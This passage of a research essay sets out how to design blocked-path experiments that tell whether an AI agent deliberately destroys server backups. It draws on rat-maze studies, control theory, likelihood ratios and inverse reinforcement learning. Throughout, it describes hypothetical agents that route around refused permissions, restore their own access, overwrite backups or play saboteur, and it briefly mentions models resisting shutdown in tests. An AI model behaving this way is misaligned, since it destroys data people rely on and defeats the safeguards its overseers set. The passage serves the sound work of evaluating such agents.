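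Tolman and Honzik's rats preferred Path 2 when they met Block A. When they met Block B and returned to the first intersection, they tended to take Path 3. A rat that had only learned to take Path 2 whenever Path 1 was closed would have taken Path 2. Tolman and Honzik took this as a sign of insight, meaning that the rats had worked out that Block B closed Path 2 as well.

The position of the block determined what the rats' choice could show. With Block A, a rat that took Path 2 showed only that it preferred the shorter of two working detours. With Block B, the choice between Path 2 and Path 3 showed whether the rat understood how the paths were connected.

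Martinet and colleagues reproduced the pattern in 40 simulated rats. In their model, a signal spreads backwards from the food through a map of the maze and weakens with distance. A block stops the signal, so the animal follows the shortest path that remains open. This shows that a fairly simple search would be enough to produce the pattern, though it doesn't prove that real rats work the same way.

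They also enlarged the maze fourfold and removed the part of the model that builds a coarser map of whole alleys. Without it, the simulated rats no longer clearly preferred the right detour at either block. Their goal hadn't changed, but the signal faded before it reached them. An experimenter who looked only at the rats' paths might have concluded that they didn't care about the food. For the same reason, an agent that fails to reroute on a large, complicated server needs a capability check before anyone treats its failure as a sign of indifference.

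On the server, deleting the folder and shortening the retention period also share a final step, in which a program removes the backup files. Overwriting leaves the files in place. The experimenter can therefore choose between two action blocks. Taking away the agent's own permission to delete the folder leaves the retention route open, much as Block A left Path 2 open. Locking the folder so that no program can remove files from it closes both routes, as Block B did, and leaves only overwriting.

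Locking the folder makes the test more informative because overwriting frees no space. Suppose an agent loses 5 points for clearing the temporary files, which was enough to make the indifferent agent shorten the retention period in the table. With the folder locked, shortening the retention period no longer frees any space, so the indifferent agent clears the files and gets 5 points. The pursuing agent also clears them, then loses another 2 points by overwriting the backups, for a total of 10 + 5 − 5 − 2 = 8. The agents again behave differently, even though this is an action block.

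The agent has to know how far the lock extends. If it learns only that its own deletion failed, an agent indifferent to the harm may still try the retention setting to free space. That attempt would count as rerouting, so the experimenter still couldn't tell whether the agent was pursuing the harm or only trying to free space. The experimenter should therefore state in the refusal that no program can remove files from the folder.

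The experimenter must leave open at least one route to the harm that the agent can use, preferably one that doesn't help it complete the task. How many more routes the test needs depends on how often an agent indifferent to the harm would take them by chance.

### Matching the remaining routes

Sometimes the only remaining route to the harm also serves the task. The experimenter then has to compare it with a harmless route, which should otherwise be as similar as possible.

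Effort is the easiest difference to reason about. Suppose the backups are read-only, deletion is forbidden, and the choice is between shortening the retention period and clearing temporary files. The indifferent agent takes whichever route is cheaper. The pursuing agent shortens the retention period as long as this costs less than 5 points more than clearing the files, because the loss is worth 5 points to it. The two agents therefore behave differently only if

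0 < effort of the harmful route − effort of the harmless route < value of the loss to the pursuing agent.

Both agents destroy the backups if the harmful route takes less effort than the harmless one. If the harmful route's extra effort exceeds the value of the loss to the agent that seeks it, neither agent destroys them. An experimenter doesn't know that value in advance, so it seems best to make the harmful route only slightly harder. If the two routes take exactly the same effort, an indifferent agent may choose either, so it could destroy the backups about half the time by chance.

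Familiarity is harder to equalise. A language model may have seen thousands of examples of people clearing temporary files and few of anyone editing the settings of this particular backup program. Its habit of clearing temporary files would then hide an interest in the backups. With a well-known backup program, familiarity could instead bias the agent towards the backup route. The experimenter could follow Tolman and Honzik's schedule and give the agent practice runs in which it has to use each route once, on a server with unimportant data. But too much practice with one route could produce a habit. The rats had more recent practice with Path 2, which makes their choice of Path 3 at Block B more convincing. An experimenter could likewise give the agent more practice with the harmless route, so that habit works against rerouting to the harm.

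The remaining routes may also differ in a cue that the experimenter has overlooked. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested rats in another maze, the sunburst maze. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, reports that they trained 56 female rats to follow a winding runway to food. A lamp behind the food was the only light in the room. The experimenters then closed the familiar path and opened several others, and the rats chose the one that led most directly towards the food. The rats may have known where the food was, but they could also have been heading for the lamp.

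Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, repeated the design with people in virtual mazes. Without a distinctive cue near the goal, participants did not choose the most direct corridor. The meta-analysis likewise found that the 1946 result replicated poorly, and it found little evidence of shortcutting. These studies concern the sunburst maze, so they don't overturn the 1930 result, in which the rats already knew all three paths. But they show that something near the goal can easily attract an animal that seems to be working out a new route.

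An error message can have the same effect as the lamp. If the refused deletion produces a message that mentions the backup program's retention settings, an indifferent agent may open those settings only because the message mentioned them. The experimenter should either leave out such hints or give an equally clear hint about the temporary files.

### What the agent meets at the block

An experimenter can block the same action by returning an error, removing the tool or explicitly prohibiting the action. An agent may reasonably respond differently to each.

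The agent can't tell from a technical error whether anyone wants the folder to stay. If the command fails because of an apparent disk fault, the agent may treat the block as something to repair. A refused permission is stronger evidence that someone intended the block, although permissions are often set wrongly by accident.

An agent can infer even less about anyone's wishes from a missing tool. If the usual delete command is absent, most agents will try another program that deletes files. That is the same route with a different program, so the experimenter has not blocked it. To make this an action block, the experimenter has to disable every tool that could delete the folder.

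An explicit prohibition can cover the action or the outcome. "Do not delete the backup folder" covers only the action. One agent may read it narrowly and conclude that it can still shorten the retention period, while another may understand that the administrator wants to keep the backups. "Free 200 GB, but keep the backups restorable" covers the outcome by making it part of the task. An indifferent agent that understood this would avoid every route that destroys the backups. If an agent shortens the retention period anyway, the task can't be its reason, so the evidence of pursuit is stronger, provided the agent knew what the setting would do.

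An explicit order to leave the backups alone makes rerouting more informative, but the experimenter learns less if the agent complies. An agent that pursues the harm may still obey a clear order, or it may hold back because the order suggests that someone is watching. An experimenter who can run several versions could start by denying permission without giving the order, then repeat the test with the order. An agent that reroutes only in the first version may have misunderstood what the administrator wanted.

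Whichever link the experimenter blocks, the test works only if the agent notices the block. Some scripts hide error messages, so an agent that runs one may believe it has deleted the folder and stop, whether or not it was pursuing the loss. With a harm block, an agent that never learns of the copy will believe that the backups are gone. In the maze schedule, doors kept Paths 2 and 3 closed until the animal had run up to Block A and come back, so it couldn't choose a detour before reaching the block. On the server, the experimenter can start every run from a saved point just after the agent has tried to delete the folder and read the refusal.

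A subject may fail to make a detour it would otherwise make, even when it has noticed the block. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* describes an observation by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler. A dog could have walked around a small wire fence, but when a highly desired object lay directly behind the wire, it kept pushing against the fence. The dog plainly wanted the object, but it could not resist the direct approach long enough to move away and go around. Similarly, an agent that sees the backup folder in every listing may spend its run repeating the refused deletion, and scoring that run as evidence of indifference would be a mistake.

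### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William T. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, offered a more general way to study what a system is trying to achieve. He treated people and animals as control systems. A control system senses some quantity, compares it with a preferred value and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Its actions also have other effects, such as the noise of the boiler, but these don't influence what it does next. Powers called them "irrelevant side effects", and an agent's incidental harms are similar.

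A simplified version of his mathematics shows how to recognise a controlled quantity. Let *d* be the change that an outside disturbance would cause in the quantity if nothing opposed it, and *e* the change that actually occurs. The system responds to *e* with an action of size *Ue*, and each unit of action changes the quantity by *V*. Therefore

*e* = *d* + *UVe*, which gives *e* = *d* / (1 − *UV*).

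If the system doesn't respond, *U* is 0 and the whole disturbance gets through. If it opposes the disturbance, *UV* is negative. Powers asked people to use a control stick to steady a bar of light on a screen while a computer disturbed its position, and estimated that *UV* was typically −30 or stronger. At −30, *e* is *d*/31, so about 3% of the disturbance remains.

The test for the controlled variable starts with a guess about which variable the system controls. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the experimenter then disturbs the system's perceptual input in various ways and observes which actions follow. If the variable changes as much as expected from the disturbance alone, the guess was probably wrong. If it hardly changes, and the system's own actions keep it steady, the guess passes the test.

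Powers applied his analysis to a rat that gets one food pellet for every *n* presses of a lever. If the rat prefers to receive *p* pellets a minute and the experimenter adds *f* free ones, it should press *n*(*p* − *f*) times a minute. If a pellet takes 10 presses and the rat prefers 6 pellets a minute, it will press 60 times a minute. If the experimenter requires 20 presses per pellet, it will press 120 times. If the experimenter goes back to 10 presses per pellet and adds 2 free pellets a minute, it will press 40 times, and with 6 free pellets it will stop. The rat presses more when food is harder to get, and has no reason to press when the food is supplied. If the lever also clicks with each press but the click is a side effect, silencing the lever should make no difference.

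On the server, the two candidate variables are the amount of free space and the number of copies from which someone can restore the data. An indifferent agent controls only the free space, while an agent pursuing the loss also tries to bring the number of copies to zero. The experimenter can disturb each variable separately. Writing a large junk file to the full disk reduces the free space without affecting the backups, and both agents should respond by freeing more. Copying the backups to another disk adds a copy without changing the free space on the full disk, so only the pursuing agent has a reason to respond.

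Adding a copy is a harm block in Powers's terms, and his test suggests repeating it in different ways. The new copy might appear on a second disk in one run and as a compressed archive on another machine in the next. If the agent removes the copy each time, with different commands, the number of copies explains its behavior better than any habit tied to one folder.

A control system acts on what it senses, so the last step is to stop it from perceiving the variable. If it still compensates, it must be controlling something else. The experimenter could put the same files on the second disk in two forms, one labelled as a copy of the backups and the other encrypted under a meaningless name. An agent that deletes both may be clearing away large files. If it deletes only the labelled one, its ability to recognise the files as backups helps to explain the deletion.

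Powers also warned that a regular response can reveal more about the surroundings than about the animal. When a bug moves across a bird's field of view, the bird turns its head by the angle needed to keep the image still. The exact relation between the bug's movement and the head's turn comes from the geometry of sight, but an observer might mistake it for a law of the bird's nervous system. Powers described the nightmare of an experimenter who finds too late that the "results were forced by his experimental design". A test would force its result in this way if changing the retention setting were the only way to free 200 GB.

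The comparison is limited because Powers's equations describe systems that respond continuously and settle quickly after a disturbance. An agent with a task may report success and shut down, and then it can't respond to a copy that appears an hour later. The experimenter therefore has to add the copy while the agent is still working, or give the agent another task on the same server.

### Design checklist

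1. Write down the harm, and draw the arrows from the action to the harm and to the task's success.
2. Use a harm block if the harm can fail while the task still succeeds. Put the saved copy where deleting it would not help the task, but where the agent can reach it.
3. If only an action block is possible, leave an easy harmless way to finish the task.
4. List the segments that several routes share, and decide which routes to the harm should survive the block.
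5. Make the harmful route slightly harder than the harmless one. Give the agent practice with both, and remove hints that point to only one of them.
6. Choose the form of the block and its exact wording before the first run, and keep them the same within each set of runs.
7. Check the log to confirm that the agent learned of the block, and run a capability check on the route to the harm.
8. Repeat the test with the harm blocked in a different way, and once with the backups disguised so that the agent can't recognise them.

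## How many alternative routes and trials are needed?

The test needs at least one route to the harm and at least one harmless way to finish the task, and the agent must be able to use both. Beyond that minimum, the mix of harmful and harmless routes matters more than their number. With a good mix, two to five independent reroutings can make pursuit of the harm the likely explanation even if it seemed very unlikely beforehand, but ten in a row barely change the odds if the mix is bad.

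### Harmful and harmless routes

If the block closes every route to the harm, the agent can't reroute to it, whatever the agent's goal. If every remaining way to free 200 GB destroys the backups, the likelihood ratio is 1, as in the earlier example with scarce temporary files.

The rates here are assumed for illustration. Suppose that after the block, five routes free 200 GB with equal effort, and only one of them, shortening the retention period, destroys the backups. An agent indifferent to the harm has no reason to prefer any route, so it takes the harmful one at a rate of 0.2. An agent pursuing the harm takes it at a rate of, say, 0.9. Taking the harmful route once therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 in favor of pursuit.

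If the experimenter put the probability of pursuit at 1% before the test, the odds were 1 to 99. One rerouting raises the odds to 4.5 to 99, a probability of about 4%. Three independent reroutings in three trials multiply the starting odds by 4.5³, or about 91, which raises the probability to only about 48% because pursuit was so improbable at the start.

Suppose that four of the five routes destroy the backups. An indifferent agent then reroutes at a rate of 0.8, so one rerouting has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Ten in a row give a combined ratio of about 3.2, which raises the probability from 1% to about 3%. A more determined agent would barely raise the ratio. No agent can reroute in more than 100% of runs, so the ratio for one rerouting can't exceed 1 divided by the chance rate, which is 1.25 here.

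The evidence is much stronger if the remaining route to the harm does nothing for the task, such as overwriting the backups in place. An indifferent agent would do that only by mistake, say in 2% of runs. A pursuing agent might do it in only 60%, since the task doesn't call for that step. A single rerouting then has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the probability of pursuit from 1% to about 23%.

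| Routes to the harm | Indifferent agent reroutes | Pursuing agent reroutes | Ratio for rerouting | Ratio for not rerouting | Reroutings in a row to get from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five useful routes | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.125 | 5 |
| Four of five useful routes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.125 | 0.5 | 58 |
| One route useless for the task | 0.02 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.41 | 2 |

Even an agent that pursues the harm would reroute to it 58 times in a row only about 0.2% of the time, so an experimenter is unlikely to see such a run. When most routes are harmful, the experimenter learns more from a trial where the agent avoids the harm than from one where it reroutes to the harm. In that case, a single avoidance halves the odds that the agent is pursuing the harm.

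Adding routes strengthens the evidence only if it lowers the proportion that are harmful. If eight of ten routes are harmful, an agent choosing at random would still take a harmful one at a rate of 0.8. If one of twenty is harmful, that chance rate falls to 0.05, and an agent that reroutes to the harm at a rate of 0.9 does so at 18 times the chance rate.

The experimenter also has to count the runs in which the agent didn't reroute. With a chance rate of 0.2, an indifferent agent reroutes at least once in ten runs about 89% of the time, so one rerouting picked out of ten runs is weak evidence of pursuit. In the five-route example, each run without rerouting multiplies the ratio by 0.125. Three reroutings in four runs give a ratio of about 11, but three in six give about 0.18, which is evidence against pursuit.

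### What sets the chance rate

The rate of 0.2 came from five equally good routes. If some take less effort than others, the experimenter needs a rule for how agents choose between them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use a common one:

P(route) = exp(value of route / λ) / sum of exp(value / λ) over all open routes

The number λ sets how random the choice is. As λ approaches 0, the agent always takes the best route, and as λ grows, it chooses more evenly among the routes. A language model may not follow this rule exactly, but the rule shows how quickly the chance rate changes with small differences in effort.

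In the same five-route example, with λ = 1, the harmful route can now require more or less effort than the four harmless ones. The pursuing agent still values the loss of the backups at 5 points.

| Effort of the harmful route | Indifferent agent reroutes | Pursuing agent reroutes | Ratio for rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points less | 65% | 99.6% | 1.5 |
| 1 point less | 40% | 99% | 2.4 |
| The same | 20% | 97% | 4.9 |
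| 1 point more | 8% | 93% | 11 |
| 2 points more | 3% | 83% | 25 |
| 6 points more | 0.06% | 8% | 136 |

The ratio rises as the harmful route gets harder, but the pursuing agent also takes that route less often. In the last row, rerouting would be very strong evidence, but more than nine in ten tests would end without it. The evidence is also weaker when the agent is more erratic. If λ is 5 and the harmful route takes 1 extra point, the pursuing agent reroutes in 36% of runs and the other agent in 17%, so the ratio drops from 11 to about 2.

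Counting routes can give the wrong chance rate even when all the routes take the same effort. Suppose each of the four harmless routes clears a different cache. An agent that first decides between clearing caches and changing settings is choosing between two options rather than five, so its chance rate may be closer to 0.5 than to 0.2. The ratio falls from 4.5 to 1.8 if the chance rate is 0.5.

It is safer to measure the rate. The experimenter could run the same agent on a matching server where the same program manages copies of installation files that anyone can download again. With nothing of value at stake, the agent's choices show how attractive the retention setting is as a way of freeing space. (If the agent is after old copies of any kind, this comparison will overstate the chance rate.)

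Establishing a very low rate takes many such runs. If the agent never overwrites the files in 50 control runs, its true rate could still be 6%, since an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of never overwriting them in 50 runs. At 6%, the ratio of 30 for overwriting the backups falls to 10.

### Repeated runs of one prompt

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of three reroutings is correct only if, under either explanation, the result of one run doesn't help predict the result of the next. Three runs of one model on one prompt usually aren't independent in this way, because any quirk in the prompt's wording affects all three.

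Suppose that one wording in eight happens to steer an indifferent agent towards the retention setting, perhaps by describing the data as outdated. With such a wording the agent reroutes 90% of the time, and with any other wording 10%. Its average rate over all wordings is still 0.2. But if the experimenter picks one wording and runs it three times, the probability that an indifferent agent reroutes every time is

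1/8 × 0.9³ + 7/8 × 0.1³ = 0.092.

A pursuing agent reroutes all three times with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the likelihood ratio is about 8 instead of 91, and the 1% prior probability of pursuit rises to about 7% instead of 48%. More runs of the same prompt can't raise the ratio above 8, because there was a one-in-eight chance from the start that the prompt's wording would account for the whole series.

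If the experimenter writes three prompts separately and runs each once, the ratio returns to 91. Other shared details can cause the same problem, so it makes sense to also vary the backup program, the folder names and the reason for needing space. Switching off the model's randomness makes the problem worse, because repeated runs may then be nearly identical.

Some of a model's habits persist through every change of wording. A model trained to check settings before it deletes anything will tend to find the retention period on any server. This habit raises the chance rate itself, so the experimenter will see its effect in the control runs with the installation files.

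### The capability check

The capability check measures how often the agent can find and use the harmful route when asked. Suppose the agent finds the retention setting only half the time. In the other runs, both kinds of agent have only harmless routes, so the pursuing agent's rate of rerouting falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the indifferent agent's from 0.2 to 0.1.

The agent's limited ability doesn't weaken the evidence from rerouting, because an agent that reroutes has shown that it can. The ratio for rerouting is still 0.45 / 0.1 = 4.5. But the ratio for not rerouting rises from 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 to 0.55 / 0.9, or about 0.61, so a run in which the backups survive is much weaker evidence of indifference.

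How often an agent finds the alternative route can reverse the conclusion. Three reroutings in six independent runs give a ratio of about 0.18 if the agent always finds the route, but 4.5³ × 0.61³, or about 21, if it finds the route half the time.

A check that tells the agent to "set the retention period to seven days" shows only whether the agent can edit the setting. To learn whether it can find the route itself, the experimenter has to ask for the result, for instance by telling it to get rid of the old copies without deleting the folder. An agent may refuse such a request because it wants to protect the data, and the experimenter could mistake the refusal for inability. Saying that the copies are test data reduces that risk.

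Each check should start in a fresh session, so that the agent doesn't carry the answer over, and should use the same permissions and time limit as the test. Even then, an agent asked to look for a route will probably find it more often than one that has to think of it unprompted. The check therefore gives an upper estimate of how often the route was available to the agent.

The harmless routes need checking as well. If the agent can use only two of the four harmless ones, it is choosing among three routes. Its chance rate is then about 0.33, which gives a rerouting a ratio of 2.7.

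### Agency and the intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, introduced the intention quotient that the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* later took up. Among the policies the agent could have followed, P_max is the highest probability of bringing about the outcome and P_min is the lowest. P_π is the probability under the agent's own policy π. Then

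agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

On the server, P_max and P_min are both 0 if no route to the backups is open. They are both 1 if every way of finishing the task destroys the backups and the comparison includes only policies that finish it. In either case, agency is 0 and the quotient is undefined. These are the same two situations in which the blocked-path test fails.

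For a sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the agency across states and weight each state's quotient by its agency, so states in which the agent could do little count less. In their example, they draw a conclusion only if average agency is at least 0.5. A quotient of 0.75 or more then counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and one of 0.25 or less counts as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Values in between are inconclusive.

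In the example, a simulated car hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The road was slippery, and a parked truck blocked the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, close to the upper threshold, but its agency was only 0.18. On average, the most dangerous driving would have raised the probability of a collision by only 18 percentage points over the safest driving, so the car's behaviour there revealed little.

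Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore generated variations of the accident, five at a time, changing where and how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. With 21 scenarios, including the original, agency reached 0.5 and the quotient rose to 0.84, so they concluded that the car showed evidence of trying to hit the pedestrian. A different driving policy needed 26 scenarios and ended with a quotient of 0.14, evidence that it was not trying to hit the pedestrian. For a third policy, the quotient settled at about 0.53, and the method was still inconclusive at its limit of 100 scenarios. Agency was already 0.64, so too little influence no longer explained the inconclusive result.

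The quotient doesn't correct for the chance rate. If four of five equally good routes destroy the backups, agency is 1, because an agent could guarantee either outcome. An indifferent agent that picks a route at random has a quotient of 0.8, which is above the threshold for intentional behaviour. *Towards Responsible AI* acknowledges that a random agent may look intentional by chance.

An agent that pursues an outcome can still have a quotient below 1. The thesis gives three reasons: the agent's training may have stopped too early, the agent may be balancing several goals, or it may have trained in an environment that differed slightly from the real one. These are also reasons to assume a rerouting rate below 1 for such an agent.

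Calculating these quantities exactly requires a description of the agent's policy and a full model of the environment, which had about 120,000 states for the car. An experimenter testing a language model on a server has neither, but can estimate P_π from repeated runs. A capability check gives a rough estimate of P_max for that agent, and asking the agent to finish the task while keeping the backups safe would give a rough estimate of P_min.

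### Identifying a reward from several environments

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. Researchers have asked how many altered environments an observer needs before only one reward function fits the agent's behaviour.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) starts with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. This behaviour could mean that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. Once the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's path reveals that y is rewarding too. In another layout, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows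 how the two rewards compare.

No experiment can remove all ambiguity about an agent's rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes none of the agent's choices. An observer also cannot rule out that the agent has the same reward everywhere, because such an agent has no reason to prefer any action and might happen to behave exactly like one with a goal.

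Apart from these limits, Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will needs only on the order of log(*d*/ε) environments, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the allowed error. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between many pairs of states at once and keeps the state it chooses from each pair. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst ones, adjusting the gamble until the agent is close to indifferent. For 1,024 states and an error of about a thousandth, this takes roughly 30 environments.

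The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the experimenter sees what it would do in every state. Since few experimenters can rearrange an environment so freely, Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in the estimated rewards stayed above 5. When each maze was chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the error fell to about 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods.

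The choice of environments made a large difference at the same number of trials. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a related example of two environments, one of which leaves strictly more reward functions possible than the other.

The agent that has the same reward everywhere resembles an indifferent agent with five equally good routes. If we assume only that such an agent chooses optimally, it could take the harmful route every time, since the other four are no better. The chance rate of 0.2 therefore depends on the further assumption that the agent chooses equally good routes with equal probability, as it does under the rule that Cao and colleagues use.

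The same rule makes an agent's choices more informative, because an experimenter can work out how strongly it prefers one option to another from how often it chooses each. The difference in value between two options is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the only open routes are clearing the temporary files, worth 7 points to the pursuing agent, and the harmful route of shortening the retention period, worth 11. With λ = 1, the agent shortens the period in 98.2% of runs and clears the files in 1.8%. The logarithm of 98.2 / 1.8 is 4, which matches the difference in value. An experimenter who knows that the harmful route takes 1 point more effort can conclude that the loss is worth 5 points to this agent.

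This works easily here because each route is a single choice with known effort. When an agent acts over many steps, the value of an action combines its immediate reward with the reward the agent expects later, and the agent's behaviour in one environment can't separate the two. For example, an agent that edits the retention setting might value the edit itself or the loss that follows hours later. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward function has *n* × *k* unknown numbers, while the agent's policy provides only *n* × (*k* − 1).

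Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent in two environments can be enough to determine its reward up to an added constant. The agent must have the same reward in both and follow the choice rule above. The environments must also differ enough in where actions lead or in how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. The observer must know λ, the discounting, the effects of every action and the exact probability of each choice.

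Exact probabilities are hard to get. In the example with the two routes, there is about a 70% chance that all 20 runs would end with a shortened retention period. The experimenter would then have no cases of the other choice to calculate the ratio with. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the equations from the two environments barely differ, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

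Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an easier way to check whether the environments differ enough. They also found that no number of environments identifies the reward when some variable changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else, as the day of the week does on the server. An agent might have a higher reward on Fridays, but it can't make Friday come sooner, so that reward never affects what it does. This gap doesn't matter for the blocked-path test, because the experimenter wants to know about an outcome that the agent can influence.

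A wrong assumption about discounting is more serious. In a toy problem with two observed policies, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports that every pair of discount factors tested was consistent with some reward function. About 40% of those functions transferred poorly to new tasks. On the server, an agent that cares little about later results might ignore the retention setting because changing it would delete the backups only hours later, even though the agent would overwrite them immediately if it could.

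Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inferring reward from behaviour always requires a model of how behaviour follows from reward, and that no simple model fully captures this for people. The blocked-path test only has to establish whether the agent places a positive value on the loss of the backups, which is less than its whole reward function. A second environment may be enough for that if it offers the right choice. But the agent must have the same aims in both environments, and a language model's aims may change with its instructions. If the experimenter changes both the prompt and the server, either could cause a change in behaviour.

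## What else can make an agent reroute to the same harm?

An agent may reroute to a harm that it isn't pursuing. Its task may lead back to the harm, or the agent may be following a habit, fixing what it takes to be a fault, responding to cues in the test, or trying things at random. Each possibility makes rerouting more probable for an agent that isn't pursuing the harm, and so lowers the likelihood ratio. To distinguish one of these explanations from pursuit, the experimenter needs a control, meaning a comparison run in which the two would lead to different behaviour. Philosophers have also objected more generally that a system can reach the same end by many paths without having a goal.

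### The task leads back to the harm

An agent that is good at its task may return to the harm because the best remaining ways to do the task also cause that harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI alignment, called a general form of this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, if designers penalize what they think is every version of a system's top-rated action, the system may next choose the most similar action that doesn't trigger the penalty. If designers told a system to make people happy but forbade it to give them heroin, it would very likely find another chemical or trick with much the same effect. People do something similar when a law bans a profitable practice and they switch to one that barely complies with its wording.

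As *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the system probably chose the banned behaviour because it scored well, and the closest variant is attractive for the same reason. Deleting the backup folder was a good way to free space because the folder held 200 GB. Shortening the retention period erases many of the same files, so it also frees space, and an indifferent agent that can no longer delete the folder may well turn to it.

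The argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy* applies under three conditions. First, the system must choose actions by their consequences, or by some other criterion that a close variant can also satisfy. Second, the environment must be too complicated for anyone to list every variant. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that a designer who bans the centre square can check that no other square works almost like it. Third, the designers must have failed to specify everything they care about. The server case meets all three conditions because the agent is looking for ways to free space, nobody has listed every script and scheduled job that could do it, and the instruction "free 200 GB" doesn't cover the backups.

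The experimenter can test this explanation by changing which files take up the most space. On a second version of the server, the backup folder holds only 2 GB and a set of caches holds the 200 GB. If the agent went to the backups because of their size, it will now go to the caches. An agent pursuing the loss still has a reason to destroy the backups, although doing so barely helps with the task. A harm block also distinguishes the two explanations, because an agent that only wanted space and already has it has no reason to destroy the surviving copy.

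If the experimenter can't rearrange the server, the analysis has to allow for its layout. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) describe a bacterium near the edge of a dish with food at the centre. The bacterium tends to move towards the food whether or not the food attracts it, because the edge limits where else it can go. They suggest calculating separate figures for bacteria near the edge and bacteria away from it. The experimenter could likewise keep separate counts for servers with few harmless routes and servers with many.

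### A learned pattern

A language model can also return to the backups because it tends to continue a session the way similar sessions continued in its training text. If people in that text usually opened the retention settings after failing to delete a backup folder, the model may do the same, whatever its reason for trying to delete the folder.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an imaginary early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. When its programmers forbid the move, it moves the queen to the left edge for the same reason. An observer who counted the misplaced queen as the harm would see rerouting, even though the program was only trying to win and playing badly.

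An experimenter can separate habit from pursuit of the harm by changing what a familiar action does. On the test server, the experimenter could make a new retention period apply only to future backups and explain this at the top of the settings file. Shortening the period would then neither free space nor destroy any old copies. An agent acting from habit might still shorten it, but an agent trying to destroy the old copies would have to find another way.

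The experimenter can also provide a route to the harm that looks nothing like a clean-up. For example, the backups could be encrypted, with the only key in a small file that the agent can reach. Overwriting the key would make the backups impossible to restore but would free no space. An agent that overwrites the key after reading what it is for is probably not repeating a pattern learned from people tidying disks.

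Biologists face a similar question when an animal approaches food. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) cites Heyes and Dickinson's argument that researchers can test for intentions in animals only under strict laboratory conditions. This implies that approaching food is not in itself a sign of intention.

### A fault to repair

Much of an agent's ordinary work is getting past errors, such as a missing file or the wrong version of a program, and users expect it to do so. An agent used to this may treat a refused deletion as one more error. It has already decided to delete the folder, so it tries to make that step work. It might restore its own permission, or get the backup program to remove the files by shortening the retention period. The backups then disappear by a different route, although the agent was only finishing a step it had started.

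An agent may reroute to the same harm because it is trying to fix a deletion that failed. Leaving an easy harmless route open doesn't rule this out, because such an agent keeps working on the deletion and never compares the open routes.

The control is to put the same refusal on a folder that nobody values, such as the installation files used earlier to measure the chance rate. If the agent gets around the refusal in 12 of 20 runs with the backups and 11 of 20 with the installation files, its persistence has little to do with the backups. If it does so in only 1 of 20 runs with the installation files, a general habit of repairing errors is a poor explanation for its persistence with the backups.

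Another comparison is to vary the wording of the refusal. An agent might reasonably try to repair a disk error, but a message stating that the administrator deliberately withdrew the permission leaves it nothing to repair. If the agent reroutes after the error message but not after the clearer one, it may have mistaken the block for a fault. However, an agent that pursues the harm might also stop, because it now expects someone to be watching.

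A harm block doesn't make any command fail, but the notice about the surviving copy should still read like routine information. Otherwise, the agent may conclude that its deletion was incomplete. A similar question comes up in the dispute over AI models that resist shutdown in tests, since a shutdown also keeps an agent from finishing its task.

### A test or a role

A test server can look contrived, with a clearly labelled backup folder, a refusal, and one conspicuous way around the refusal. A model may infer that someone has set it a puzzle and carry out the apparent solution, especially if it believes the data are fake. The prompt can also suggest a role. If the instruction is "let nothing stop you" and the disk contains a note about auditors inspecting the backups tomorrow, a model that is good at continuing stories may sabotage the backups because that fits the story.

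An agent that plays the saboteur acts to destroy the backups, so in that run it is pursuing the loss. But that doesn't show it was pursuing the loss in the original incident, when there was no note about auditors. If the original prompt contained the same suggestion, the agent may have been pursuing the loss then too, and the administrator may be able to stop it by rewriting the prompt.

Even a modest chance of role-play weakens strong evidence. When the only route to the harm was useless for the task, a pursuing agent rerouted in 60% of runs and an indifferent one in 2%, which gave a ratio of 30. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something in the test prompt makes an otherwise indifferent agent play a saboteur, who also reroutes in 60% of runs. The probability of rerouting without any pursuit in the original incident is then

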